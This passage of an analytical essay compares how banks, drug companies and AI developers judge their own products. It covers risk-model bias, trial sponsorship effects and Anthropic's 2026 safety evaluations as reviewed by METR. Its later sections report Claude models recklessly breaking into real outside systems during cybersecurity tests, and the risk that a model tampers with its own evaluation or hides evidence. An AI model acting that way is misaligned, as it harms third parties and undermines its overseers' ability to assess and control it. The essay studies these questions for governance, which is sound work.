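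The staff had some reason to distrust the old figures. The analyst who built the new model told Senate investigators that the bank's losses should have exceeded one of its value-at-risk figures on about five days in 100, but hadn't done so once in the previous year. Part of the fall in reported risk was accidental. Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013) reports that the bank's own review found a formula error that made the figure too low. But a manager had asked the analyst for a model that would produce lower figures, and people who want a lower figure have little reason to look for errors that reduce it.

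The bank used this model to set internal limits and produce figures for investors, and a separate one to determine its regulatory capital. But the office was also trying to reduce its capital requirement, which depends on risk-weighted assets. In December 2011 a manager proposed cutting the office's risk-weighted assets by about $7 billion through changes to models and only $2 billion through changes to positions.

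At the end of February 2012, another of the bank's models predicted that the office could lose $6.3 billion in a year. A senior risk manager called the result "garbage" but later testified that it had been right. If managers had acted on that figure, the bank could have avoided the largest trades, which came in the second half of March.

### The case for letting banks use their own models

Banks know their borrowers better than regulators do, and a fixed risk weight leaves out most of what they know. Behn and colleagues found that the models regulators had already approved were better at distinguishing borrowers who would default from those who would not. But a model can rank borrowers correctly and still underestimate their overall default rate, and the ranking doesn't show how much capital the bank needs in total.

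The bias was absent among the German banks with the most capital, whose modelled estimates did not fall short of actual defaults. A conflict of interest seems to do the most damage when the assessor urgently needs a favourable result.

German banks had to use a risk model internally for at least three years before regulators would approve it, and then check it against actual defaults every year. These checks probably prevented worse errors, but at many banks they had to cover more than 100 models with thousands of parameters in total. Approval also couldn't ensure that staff would keep entering unfavourable information afterwards. A US regulator found that JPMorgan was using 40 value-at-risk models that the bank's own validation group had rejected.

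### A floor under the models

The Basel Committee responded by limiting how far a bank's own models can lower its capital requirement. Under the final version of Basel III, the modelled requirement can't fall below 72.5 per cent of the requirement under the standard weights. If a bank needs €8 billion of capital under the standard weights and €4 billion under its own models, the floor raises the requirement to €5.8 billion.

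The floor limits the damage from a biased model but doesn't make the model more accurate. If the same bank needed €7.5 billion and its models showed €6 billion, the floor would have no effect. If its loans were safe enough to need only €4 billion, the bank would have to hold €1.8 billion more than necessary and would have less reason to choose safe borrowers.

US regulators included a 72.5 per cent floor in a 2023 proposal, according to Simpson Thacher's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026). In March 2026 they replaced that proposal with one that, according to RegAlert's *Regulatory Capital Rule* (2026), would remove internal models for credit risk and for operational risk, which includes losses from fraud and system failures. Hogan Lovells' *Federal banking agencies issue long-awaited Basel III endgame reproposal* explains that the largest banks would mostly use standardised weights instead.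 A floor under modelled credit risk is unnecessary if banks can't use the models.

The public had until June 18 to comment, and the final rules would take effect two calendar quarters after adoption, according to Fox Rothschild's *Federal Reserve and Banking Agencies Announce Sweeping Overhaul of Bank Capital Rules* (2026). The law firm considers the new proposal much more favourable to most banks than the 2023 version. Regulators can therefore stop letting banks measure their own risk and still require less of them overall.

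Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2025), in *Model-Based Capital Regulation*, see advantages in simpler rules, such as a leverage ratio, which sets a bank's required capital as a share of its assets without adjusting for risk. Under such a rule, a bank gains nothing by underestimating risk. But the rule brings back the problem of 1988, because a safe loan needs as much capital as a risky one.

### Daily losses and rare disasters

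Researchers could detect the banks' bias because they could compare the estimates with thousands of defaults and trading days. An AI developer's estimates of common failures could be tested similarly. If a developer predicted how often its agent would delete the wrong file, customers' experience over millions of tasks would soon show whether the prediction was too low. But someone other than the developer would have to count the failures. JPMorgan's traders, for example, overvalued their own positions, and the bank later had to add $660 million to its reported losses for the first quarter of 2012.

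Estimates of rare disasters are much harder to test. The bank in the trading example exceeded its reported figure about three times as often as it should have, and the error would probably show within a year. Suppose a developer makes an equally large error about a disaster, putting the chance at 1 per cent a year when it is really 3 per cent. The chance of ten years without a disaster would be 90 per cent at the lower rate and 74 per cent at the higher one. Ten years without a disaster would therefore be weak evidence that the developer's estimate was right, and the developer would have replaced the system many times by then.

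Regulators could set a similar floor for AI agents by requiring a minimum amount of human review for the most dangerous tasks, whatever the developer's own tests showed. That would limit the harm a lenient judgement could do before a disaster exposed it, but it would also require some unnecessary review of safe agents. Choosing the level of the floor would be harder than it was for banks, because bank regulators could use a percentage of standard weights they already had, and there is no comparable standard for how much review an AI agent needs.

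## Drug companies that test their own products

Drug regulation divides the work differently from banking. The company tests its own drug and produces most of the evidence for the decision, but a regulator that doesn't sell drugs decides whether the drug can go on the market.

### Who tests and who decides

In the United States, a company designs, pays for and runs the trials of its drug, then sends the results to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The agency's doctors, statisticians and other scientists review the data and approve the drug if its benefits outweigh its known risks. According to the FDA's *Development & Approval Process*, the agency doesn't test drugs itself, though it does limited research.

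Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) explain in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* that drug companies must register with the FDA every trial they intend to use in an application, and state beforehand how they will collect and analyse the data. They must then report the results of the planned analyses and hand over the raw data for FDA statisticians to check. This makes it hard to hide a failed trial from the FDA. But doctors mostly learn about drugs from medical journals, where companies have had more freedom in what they report.

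### What the FDA saw and what doctors could read

Turner and colleagues used the FDA's files to find out what was missing from the journals. They traced 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, involving 12,564 patients. In a follow-up, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) did the same for 30 trials of four newer antidepressants, which the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013.

| Trials, by the FDA's judgement | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Not published |
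|---|---|---|---|
| Older drugs, positive (38) | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Older drugs, negative or questionable (36) | 11 | 3 | 22 |
| Newer drugs, positive (15) | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Newer drugs, negative (15) | 2 | 7 | 6 |

Journals reported positive results in 48 of the 51 published trials of the older drugs, or 94 per cent, but the FDA judged only 51 per cent of all the trials positive, including unpublished ones. The drugs' average advantage over a placebo was 0.41 standard deviations in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's files, so the journals exaggerated a real benefit by about a third. Turner and colleagues couldn't tell how often companies had failed to submit a paper and how often journals had rejected one.

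Reporting improved for the newer drugs. The share of unsuccessful trials that journals reported openly rose from about a tenth to almost half, and the exaggeration fell from 0.10 to 0.05 standard deviations. But for one of these drugs, vilazodone, journals published only two successful trials, while the FDA also knew of five unsuccessful ones. Three of those five used only doses of 20 mg or less, whereas both successful trials used 40 mg. The low doses might explain some of the failures, but doctors couldn't consider that if they didn't know about the trials.

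### The same drugs with different sponsors

Favourable results are published more often than unfavourable ones. This is called publication bias, and it is one reason why company-funded research looks more favourable than other research. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) combined the findings of 75 papers that compared drug and device studies by funding source. Industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to report favourable results on whether a product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable conclusions. If half of the other studies had favourable results, about 64 per cent of the industry-sponsored ones would.

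The review provides little evidence on whether sponsors understate harm. Its estimate for results on side effects was 1.37, but this came from only four papers, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.64 to 2.93. This gap matters when applying the evidence to AI safety, where harm is the main concern.

A company might also get better results because it pays for trials of better drugs. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) dealt with this by comparing trials that tested the same pairs of psychiatric drugs but had different sponsors. For example, Wyeth, which made the antidepressant Effexor, alone funded 14 trials of it against its rival Prozac. Effexor did better in 12 of them, but in only one of three trials with other funding.

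Across 509 published trials, a drug's measured advantage was 49 per cent larger when its maker or seller was involved. The drug was also 10 percentage points more likely to show a statistically significant advantage; the average likelihood was 24 per cent. Companies did choose more effective drugs to test, but this comparison removes that difference. Sponsored trials also tended to take place earlier in a drug's life, but accounting for this reduced the effect only slightly.

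### How to get a favourable result without false data

A company can influence a trial at several stages while reporting every number accurately.

A company testing its own drug first chooses what to compare it with. A new drug will usually look better against a placebo than against the best existing treatment. *The Impact of Industry Funding on Randomized Controlled Trials of Biologic Therapies* examined 157 trials published in leading medical journals from 2018 to 2020 and found that industry-funded trials more often used a placebo or no comparison treatment. A placebo can be a sensible choice because it shows whether a drug works at all, but it doesn't show whether patients should switch to the new drug.

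The company also chooses the doses. *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* (Heres, Davis and colleagues, 2006) reviewed company-funded trials that compared drugs for schizophrenia. Some trials funded by risperidone's rivals allowed up to 12 mg of it a day, although earlier research had found more side effects and no extra benefit above 8 mg. Other trials limited olanzapine to 15 mg, which ruled out its most effective dose of 20 mg. Heres and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't prove these choices changed the results.

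A trial's outcome is the measure used to judge whether the drug has worked. In *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons*, Bero, Oostvogel and colleagues (2007) studied 192 trials of statins, which lower cholesterol. All but three measured only indirect signs of benefit, such as cholesterol levels, and not heart attacks, strokes or deaths. Indirect measures give quicker results, but a drug that improves them more may not save more lives.

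Choosing which outcome to emphasise after seeing the data can make a useless drug look effective. Suppose such a drug has a 2.5 per cent chance of appearing beneficial on any one measure. If a trial has 20 independent measures, the chance that at least one looks good is 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40 per cent. Measures in real trials tend to move together, which lowers the figure. In the 11 older antidepressant trials that journals wrongly presented as positive, the papers highlighted a favourable result as if it were the main one. Nine of the papers left out the planned main result.

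A company can also choose how to analyse the results, including how to count patients who drop out. Two trials of the antidepressant desvenlafaxine failed when analysed by the method agreed with the FDA. A journal article combined them, handled dropouts differently and reported a significant benefit. Turner and colleagues calculated that combining the trials would not have produced a significant result without the change of method. A company can also set a low threshold for success. Heres and colleagues criticise trials in which a new drug would have counted as being as good as its rival if it achieved just over 60 per cent of the rival's effect.

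Finally, the company decides what to submit for publication and how to describe it. Oostrom estimates that unpublished trials could account for between half and nine-tenths of the sponsorship effect, though this depends on strong assumptions about those trials. The company can also summarise published results in a flattering way. Heres and colleagues had two doctors read 30 abstracts with the drugs' names hidden, and 27 favoured the sponsor's drug.

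### Whether companies simply run better trials

Drug companies have money, experienced staff and a regulator checking their work, so they may run better trials than universities. The Cochrane review found that industry-sponsored studies were more likely to have satisfactory blinding, which means that people in the trial don't know who is getting which treatment. It detected no difference on the other standard measures of quality.

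Better blinding should make a drug look less effective, because it prevents hope from influencing the results. The statin trials with adequate blinding were indeed less likely to favour the drug being tested. But among the 95 industry-funded trials, the odds of a favourable result were about 20 times higher when the drug's maker had paid for the trial, even after Bero and colleagues adjusted for blinding, sample size and other factors. If trials funded by other companies favoured the drug half the time, its maker's trials would favour it about 95 per cent of the time. The estimate is very imprecise, but even the low end of its range would imply 81 per cent.

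The strongest contrary evidence comes from *A Meta-Analysis of Head-to-Head Comparisons of Second-Generation Antipsychotics*, which combined 78 blinded trials of schizophrenia drugs. Leaving out the company-sponsored trials didn't change the main results, and sponsorship had a detectable effect on the comparison of only one pair of drugs. Two trials sponsored by the maker of aripiprazole found it less effective than olanzapine.

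Both findings can be true. The meta-analysis used outcomes its researchers had chosen beforehand, so a flattering abstract couldn't affect the result. It also excluded unblinded trials, because earlier work had found that they favoured the sponsor. Oostrom likewise found no clear sponsorship effect for schizophrenia drugs alone, but had too few trials to rule one out. A financial interest seems to distort results less when researchers have fewer choices to make after the data come in.

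### What advance registration changed

One way to remove those choices is to make researchers publicly register a trial and its main outcome before they know the results. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) looked at 55 large heart trials funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, a US government agency. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on the main outcome. Only 2 of the 25 published from 2000 onwards did.

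All 25 of the later trials were registered before publication, while none of the earlier ones were. Twelve of the later trials found a significant benefit on some heart-related measure other than the main outcome. If their researchers had been free to call that measure the main outcome, the success rate might have been similar to the rate before 2000.

This is suggestive, but the comparison can't separate the effect of registration from other changes around 2000. Ordinary heart care had improved, which made it harder for an extra treatment to help, and the institute had become more involved in running the trials. Registration might also affect company-run trials differently, since the government was the main funder here. But 23 of the 25 later trials had some company money or free medicines, and nearly all of them still failed to show a benefit.

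Oostrom found that the sponsorship effect shrank after 2005, when leading medical journals began requiring trials to be registered in advance. Attitudes to openness were changing at the same time, so registration may not be the only cause. *How Can the Evidence from Global Large-scale Clinical Trials for Cardiovascular Diseases be Improved?* reports that, even among trials in a public registry, 30 of 55 industry-funded trials succeeded, compared with 7 of 28 others. The two groups were testing different treatments, so bias may not explain the whole difference.

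Registration also works only if someone enforces it. A 2007 US law requires many trials to report their results publicly, but by the time of the 2022 antidepressant study, the government had left more than $5 billion in potential fines uncollected. Some journals that required registration were still publishing unregistered trials.

### The regulator's own income

The FDA also depends on the industry for money. RAPS, an association for people who work in regulatory affairs, reports that about half of the agency's budget comes from fees paid by the companies it regulates. In the 2025 financial year, the fee for an application with clinical data was $4.3 million. BIO (2026), a biotechnology trade group, credits the fees with largely ending the delays in getting new drugs to Americans.

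A company pays to have its application reviewed and can't choose a more lenient regulator for the US market, so the FDA doesn't risk losing a customer when it refuses a drug. The pressure comes from the industry as a whole, because the agency's authority to collect drug fees expires in September 2027 unless Congress renews it, and the FDA negotiates its plans with the industry beforehand. According to FDA minutes from 2026, company representatives objected that the agency had used fees to help pay severance to staff it had laid off, and they wanted more control over how it spends the money.

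Companies have a legitimate interest in getting the reviews they pay for, and faster reviews aren't necessarily more lenient. As a safeguard, the FDA can collect the fees only if Congress maintains a set level of public funding, according to American Action Forum, a policy institute. But the FDA would lose much of its staff without the industry's fees, so it has a reason to keep the industry reasonably satisfied, even if no single decision depends on it.

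### The same choices in AI testing

An AI developer makes similar choices when it tests an agent.

| Choice | In a drug trial | In a test of an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Placebo or best existing drug | Older, less reliable agent or careful human worker |
| Dose | Amount of each drug | Number of attempts, time and tools the agent gets |
| Outcome | Cholesterol or heart attacks | Finished tasks or unauthorised actions |
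| Analysis | Treatment of dropouts | Treatment of crashed or ambiguous runs |
| Publication | Trials that reach a journal | Tests that reach the system card |

A developer can miss rare failures by running too few tests. An agent that does something harmful once in every 1,000 runs has only about a 10 per cent chance of doing so during 100 test runs, but a 95 per cent chance over 3,000. A developer that stops after 100 runs can probably report truthfully that it found no failures, even though customers who run the agent millions of times will encounter thousands.

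The developer also chooses which version to test. A drug company has to sell the same substance it tested, but an AI developer can test an early version and release a later one, or test an agent with safeguards that some customers can turn off. The published result may then be accurate for a version that few people use.

Advance registration would be harder to apply to AI. Oostrom cites an average cost of $35 million for a late-stage drug trial, so a company can't repeat one until it gets the answer it wants. A developer can often rerun a test the same day with slightly different instructions. If an unsafe agent has a 10 per cent chance of passing on each attempt and the attempts are independent, it has a 65 per cent chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. A public register would therefore have to include every attempt, or an outsider would have to keep the test secret until the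 developer had settled on a final version.

Turner and colleagues could measure what was missing from the journals only because the FDA had a list of the trials. Checking the quality of each published test, however carefully, would not reveal the missing ones. To find similar gaps in a system card, someone outside the company would need a complete record of the tests the developer planned and ran, including those it abandoned.

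## How AI developers judge their own models

A drug company tests its own product, but the FDA decides whether to approve it. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, its own employees set the pass mark, ran most of the tests, interpreted the results and approved the release.

### From test to signature

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 describes how the company tests whether its models can automate AI research. Such a model might speed up AI development so much that Anthropic's methods of assessing risk couldn't keep up. At the time, the company's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, required extra safeguards for any model that could do all the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at Anthropic.

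An internal Anthropic team called Takeoff Intel tested Opus 4.6 for this ability and wrote a report, which a second internal team, Alignment Stress Testing, criticised. The report and the criticism went to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer and chief executive, who made the final decision. Anthropic consulted outside experts on the final results, and the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research examined other aspects of the model's behaviour.

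Parts of this process guard against wishful thinking. The stress-testing team's job is to find problems. Anthropic also tested several versions of the model during training and counted the highest score any of them achieved, which makes a dangerous ability harder to miss.

Under time pressure, Anthropic used Opus 4.6 to fix the software that tested the model and to analyse the results. Anthropic acknowledges that a model with harmful goals could influence its own assessment this way, but it considered the risk small, partly because it had found no evidence of such goals. That reasoning is somewhat circular, since a model that could tamper with its tests might also be able to hide the evidence.

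### A survey of 16 employees

By February most of Anthropic's automated tests of research ability had become too easy to be useful. In one, the model had to speed up a piece of software. Anthropic had equated a 300-fold speedup with 40 hours of expert work, and Opus 4.6 achieved a 427-fold speedup with an experimental set of supporting tools. Anthropic therefore based its decision mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff.

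In a survey, Anthropic asked 16 people whether three months of work on the model's supporting tools would more likely than not enable it to replace an entry-level researcher. Eleven considered this unlikely, three considered it likely and two thought the model could already do it. Anthropic then contacted the other five and concluded that each had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection. It reported the result as 0 out of 16.

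Anthropic had a reason to go back to the people whose answers suggested the model was dangerous, because several had given other answers that didn't fit, such as doubting that the model could handle a week-long task even with human help. It also published the original answers, so readers could see what had changed. But it didn't contact anyone else. If four people had misread the question, and two overrated the model as a result while two underrated it, this method would have corrected only the two who overrated it.

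Anthropic also had not decided beforehand how many "yes" answers would put the model over the threshold. It broadly expected "many", across most or all of its departments. It could have set a number, as it did for other tests. For example, it registered its criteria in advance for a trial of whether the model helped biologists develop new methods.

### METR's review

Anthropic relied on the same survey in its February Risk Report, where it argued that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found the evidence inadequate.

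METR's most serious criticism of the survey was that its lowest answer, "unlikely", covered any chance below 50 per cent. All 16 employees could have thought the model had a 45 per cent chance of replacing a researcher, and the result would still have been 0 out of 16.

The form's wording also suggested an answer, since the table containing the main question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. METR considered this and the small sample minor problems. Even if Anthropic had chosen the 16 respondents at random and all had sincerely answered "unlikely", about one in six of its technical staff could have disagreed without the survey detecting it.

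METR also learned that one of the five people Anthropic contacted again had never directly answered the question. Anthropic said this person "was clearly answering something different". In its original review, METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. METR dropped the objection from the updated review because it expected Anthropic to correct this. METR had no reason to believe that Anthropic had strongly pressured the five, although it saw only summaries of those conversations.

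METR's general distrust of such surveys came from its own research. In a trial it published in 2025, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them about 20 per cent faster when it had made them 19 per cent slower. That mistake makes AI look more capable, so staff who misjudge how much AI helps them would not necessarily err towards the answer that suited Anthropic.

The argument also had a gap. A model that can't replace a researcher might still run all the experiments while people choose the direction, and that could speed up AI development dramatically.

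Despite all this, METR agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of use without any credible report that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. Little of this evidence existed when Anthropic released the model. Anthropic was probably right, but its survey could hardly have revealed a mistake.

Greed alone does not easily explain the weak survey, because a "yes" would have added few requirements for Anthropic. A model over the threshold needed a certain level of security, which Opus 4.6 already had, and a written case that the company had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals of its own. Anthropic had promised to write such a report anyway and published it within days of the release. METR (2026) also reviewed that report and found its evidence generally clear.

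### Pass marks that move

Anthropic changed some of its safety thresholds as its models improved. In one trial for Opus 4.6, experts used the model to plan how to reconstruct a virus. Anthropic had previously treated an average of fewer than 4.5 critical mistakes out of 18 as an important sign of danger. After consulting experts, it lowered that threshold to 1.8, which made it harder for a model to count as dangerous. The change didn't affect the result here, because the experts averaged 6.6 critical mistakes. It may also have been right, since one critical mistake can ruin a laboratory procedure. But outsiders would find such a change easier to trust if Anthropic had made it before building the model being tested.

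The threshold for automated research had also changed by April, when Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos Preview. A model now had to be able to replace the company's research staff as a whole at a competitive cost, or dramatically accelerate AI progress, for example by doubling its pace. This is a higher threshold than replacing one entry-level researcher, but arguably a better one, because it covers acceleration without full automation, which METR considered dangerous. *Autonomy Threat Models*, a summary of the assessment, reports that Anthropic again surveyed staff, this time 18 people, because the model had outperformed the best humans on all its automated research tasks.

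Anthropic's judgements during 2026 were as follows.

| Month | Model or document | Anthropic's judgement on automated AI research |
|---|---|---|
| February | Claude Opus 4.6 | Below the threshold, by an unclear margin |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | Below the new threshold, with less confidence than for any earlier model |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Below the threshold and not close to replacing research staff |
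| August | Risk Report | Research significantly faster, but less than twice as fast |
| September | Claude Mythos 5.1 | Low risk, with the model well below human researchers |
| Early November | Filing for its share offering | Might "imminently meet" the threshold |
| November | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Threshold not triggered |

### Is 1.97 less than two?

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains the version of Anthropic's research threshold that took effect in July. A model crosses it if Anthropic's AI progress is, or will soon be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and if AI is a plausible cause of the speedup. The table of contents of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists another update to the threshold.

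In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain, with a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

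The public wording made a close call sound settled, though nothing in it was false. If an estimate of 1.97 had a margin of error of only 0.3 either way, there would be a more than 40 per cent chance that the true figure was above two. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

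METR published a second study the same day, based on data and interviews from inside Anthropic. Most of the team concluded that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main calculation gave a factor of 1.9, but different assumptions about the difficulty of the test tasks could give anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9. METR subjectively estimated that AI accounted for roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration.

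Readers can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because that evidence could help other developers go faster. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

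Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't involved in the study, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. The policy's wording, which only requires AI to be a plausible cause, partly supports this. But Anthropic had a fairly slow period before late 2025, so METR's comparison may make the acceleration look larger than it would if measured against the company's fastest earlier rate.

A few days later Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 and again decided that the model had not crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, rejects that decision and argues that such judgements come down to "vibes", meaning that the company gathers a lot of data and then goes by its overall impression. Mowshowitz thinks this usually produces good decisions and agrees with Anthropic's decision on biological weapons, but wants to know what biology result would have crossed the threshold.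 Without an answer, outsiders can't tell whether the company would ever fail its own model.

### The end of the pause commitment

Anthropic's original policy, from September 2023, required the company to stop training and launching more capable models if it couldn't get the safeguards for them ready. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped that commitment. The company now publishes nonbinding safety goals and grades its own progress toward them.

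Anthropic (2026) gives three main reasons. First, the thresholds were more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most quick biology tests, so these tests could no longer show that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that it was high either. Second, governments had acted slowly. Third, some of the strongest safeguards might be impossible for one company to put in place alone. For example, the research organisation RAND had concluded that it was not currently possible to protect a model from the most capable state hackers. Anthropic says it could have defined the future safeguards to be easy to meet, but that this would have defeated the policy's purpose.

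Perrigo reported in *TIME* (*Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, 2026) that Anthropic would now delay development only if it believed both that it was leading the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Chris Painter, METR's policy director, told Perrigo that the change was understandable, but worried that without fixed thresholds the danger could grow slowly and never set off an alarm.

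Anthropic's first reason is that danger is hard to measure. The other two are about the disadvantages of acting alone, and they would apply even if the tests were perfect. A commitment to pause, like the advance registration of a drug trial, is most useful when the result is inconvenient. Anthropic changed the rule openly and before it reached the levels in question, which is better than quietly breaking it. The old policy had also done some good, because it led the company to build filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. But outsiders now have less reason to expect Anthropic to stop when stopping is expensive.

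### When rivals can lower the bar

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have similar policies, and insiders make the final decision at all three companies. The table describes OpenAI's Preparedness Framework as of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework as of February 2025.

| Developer | Who decides | How rivals' behaviour matters |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | It plans some safeguards whatever others do, and recommends stronger ones for the whole industry |
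| OpenAI | Company leaders, on the advice of an internal safety group and with oversight from a board committee | It may relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | Internal governance councils | It may make its own safeguards depend on whether others adopt similar ones |

OpenAI's clause requires the company to announce any adjustment publicly. The company must also confirm, by its own judgement, that the risk has changed and that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

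There is a reasonable argument for such clauses. If a dangerous system is already on the market, a more careful company may prevent little harm by holding back its own, and it would lose customers to a less careful one. But the clauses could let the least careful developer set the standard for everyone. If one company releases a model with weak safeguards, a second can cite it as a reason to relax its own, and a third can cite both. Each might be right that its own release adds little risk, even though the releases together add a lot.

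The companies also set different thresholds for how much a model can speed up AI research. One sign that puts a model at OpenAI's highest risk level is producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the pace. A model that tripled the speed of research would pass Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's highest one, though it would probably reach a lower OpenAI level. Google DeepMind's framework refers to progress substantially faster than in the past. These differences suggest that nobody knows how much acceleration is dangerous.

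In July 2025, OpenAI also erred on the side of caution by applying its stronger biological safeguards to ChatGPT agent, a system that can operate a web browser, without definite evidence that the system had reached the threshold. Like Anthropic's extra report on Opus 4.6, this shows that companies in doubt sometimes act against their immediate interest, at least when they can still sell the product.

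### Who decides when Claude has earned more autonomy

These frameworks deal with catastrophes and don't settle when an agent can work with fewer approvals. Claude's constitution discusses that question more directly. It says that Anthropic expects to extend autonomy as trust grows, and that Anthropic has the final say. Askell and colleagues treat giving AI systems irrevocable power as a much more serious step, which they want to avoid for now.

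Claude's constitution, written by Anthropic, bases the company's final say on its responsibility under current laws and norms for training and overseeing Claude, not on any special wisdom. It argues that a model that chose a different overseer for itself would be dangerous. It also says that Anthropic has internal mechanisms to stop its own official processes from misusing Claude, and that the company wants to strengthen them in ways that help outsiders trust it.

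Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude may not decide for itself that it deserves less supervision. This rule is sensible, because a model that could do so would be much harder to control. But it doesn't help a customer who wants to know whether Anthropic has judged Claude correctly. The constitution doesn't specify a test that Claude must pass before it gets more autonomy, or require anyone outside Anthropic to agree.

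Anthropic also asked Claude to review its assessment of misalignment, the risk that models pursue goals their developers didn't intend, and included the review in its August Risk Report. Claude may notice errors that people miss, but it isn't an independent reviewer when the assessment is about Claude models.

### When agents broke into real systems

In 2026, several developers had to judge agents that had already done something wrong. Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, but a setup error had left them connected to the internet.

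In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic (2026) judged its own models' behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment. UK government testers reported a separate incident involving a Claude model.

Meta confirmed a similar incident, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026). Google also confirmed that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems, according to *The Indian Express*. After an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, METR briefly and independently investigated how the agents had behaved and reasoned.

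Anthropic's finding of misalignment carries some weight because it was bad for the company, which could have blamed the faulty set-up alone. But secrecy would have been risky, since the owners of the affected systems might have discovered the intrusions themselves. The finding that the models hid nothing is more favourable to Anthropic, so it most needs to be checked against the full records by an outsider.

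Anthropic's general assessment of its models also changed shortly after the incidents, possibly because of them. In July Anthropic assessed the overall alignment risk from Claude Opus 5 as very low. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the mid-August report raised the estimated risk of misalignment in high-stakes settings to "low". Anthropic then judged Mythos 5.1 fit for release in September.

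Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) conducted an outside review of the August report's section on misalignment for METR. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* describes their work as relatively lightweight and based only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions.

### Telling bias from immature science

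Immature science should produce mistakes in both directions, while bias should mostly produce mistakes that suit the company. In the Opus 4.6 survey, the range of answers, the wording of the form, the choice of whom to contact again and the treatment of the missing answer all made the model look safer. The form also asked about "modest" improvements to the model's tools, but the Risk Report left out that word, which made the negative result sound stronger. If each of these five choices had been equally likely to make the model look safer or less safe, all five would have made it look safer only about 3 per cent of the time.

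That figure exaggerates the case for bias. The same people probably made several of the choices together, so the choices weren't independent. METR was also looking for reasons why the risk might be higher than Anthropic claimed, so it was less likely to list choices that were too cautious. Some were, such as using the best score from any version of the model.

A gap in Anthropic's safeguards is similarly ambiguous. Anthropic disclosed in its August report that its filters for dangerous chemical and biological requests had been incomplete for eleven months before anyone noticed. This looks like an ordinary engineering failure, and Anthropic reported it against its own interest. But customers complain when a filter blocks too much, while blocking too little can go unnoticed. JPMorgan's staff likewise had little reason to look for a spreadsheet error that made their risk look smaller.

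There is strong evidence that the science of evaluating models is immature. METR doesn't sell models and had access to internal data, but still couldn't tell whether Anthropic's progress had sped up by a factor closer to 1.1 or 2.9. A company with no financial interest would have faced the same saturated tests and vague thresholds, and might also have asked its staff.

Bias is a better explanation for mistakes that were easy to avoid. A test that can measure months of research work is difficult and expensive to build, but it takes no extra effort to write "roughly two" instead of "not yet by a factor of 2", and very little to add a lower answer to a survey. METR recommended an option such as "very unlikely", defined as a less than 1 per cent chance. Anthropic could fairly have said in February that it hadn't thought of this, but it would have a much weaker excuse for leaving such an option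 out of later surveys.

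## A developer drops human approval by default: Claude Code in 2026

Claude's constitution sets no test for extending autonomy, so Anthropic had to choose one in 2026, when it turned off Claude Code's approval prompts by default for most users. The company published the test's pass mark and much of its evidence, so outsiders can examine this decision in unusual detail.

### From an option to the default

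In March, when manual approval was still the default, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced an alternative in which an automated check approves or blocks actions for the user. The mode was an optional preview for one type of plan, and Anthropic recommended using it in isolated environments, where a mistake can do little damage.

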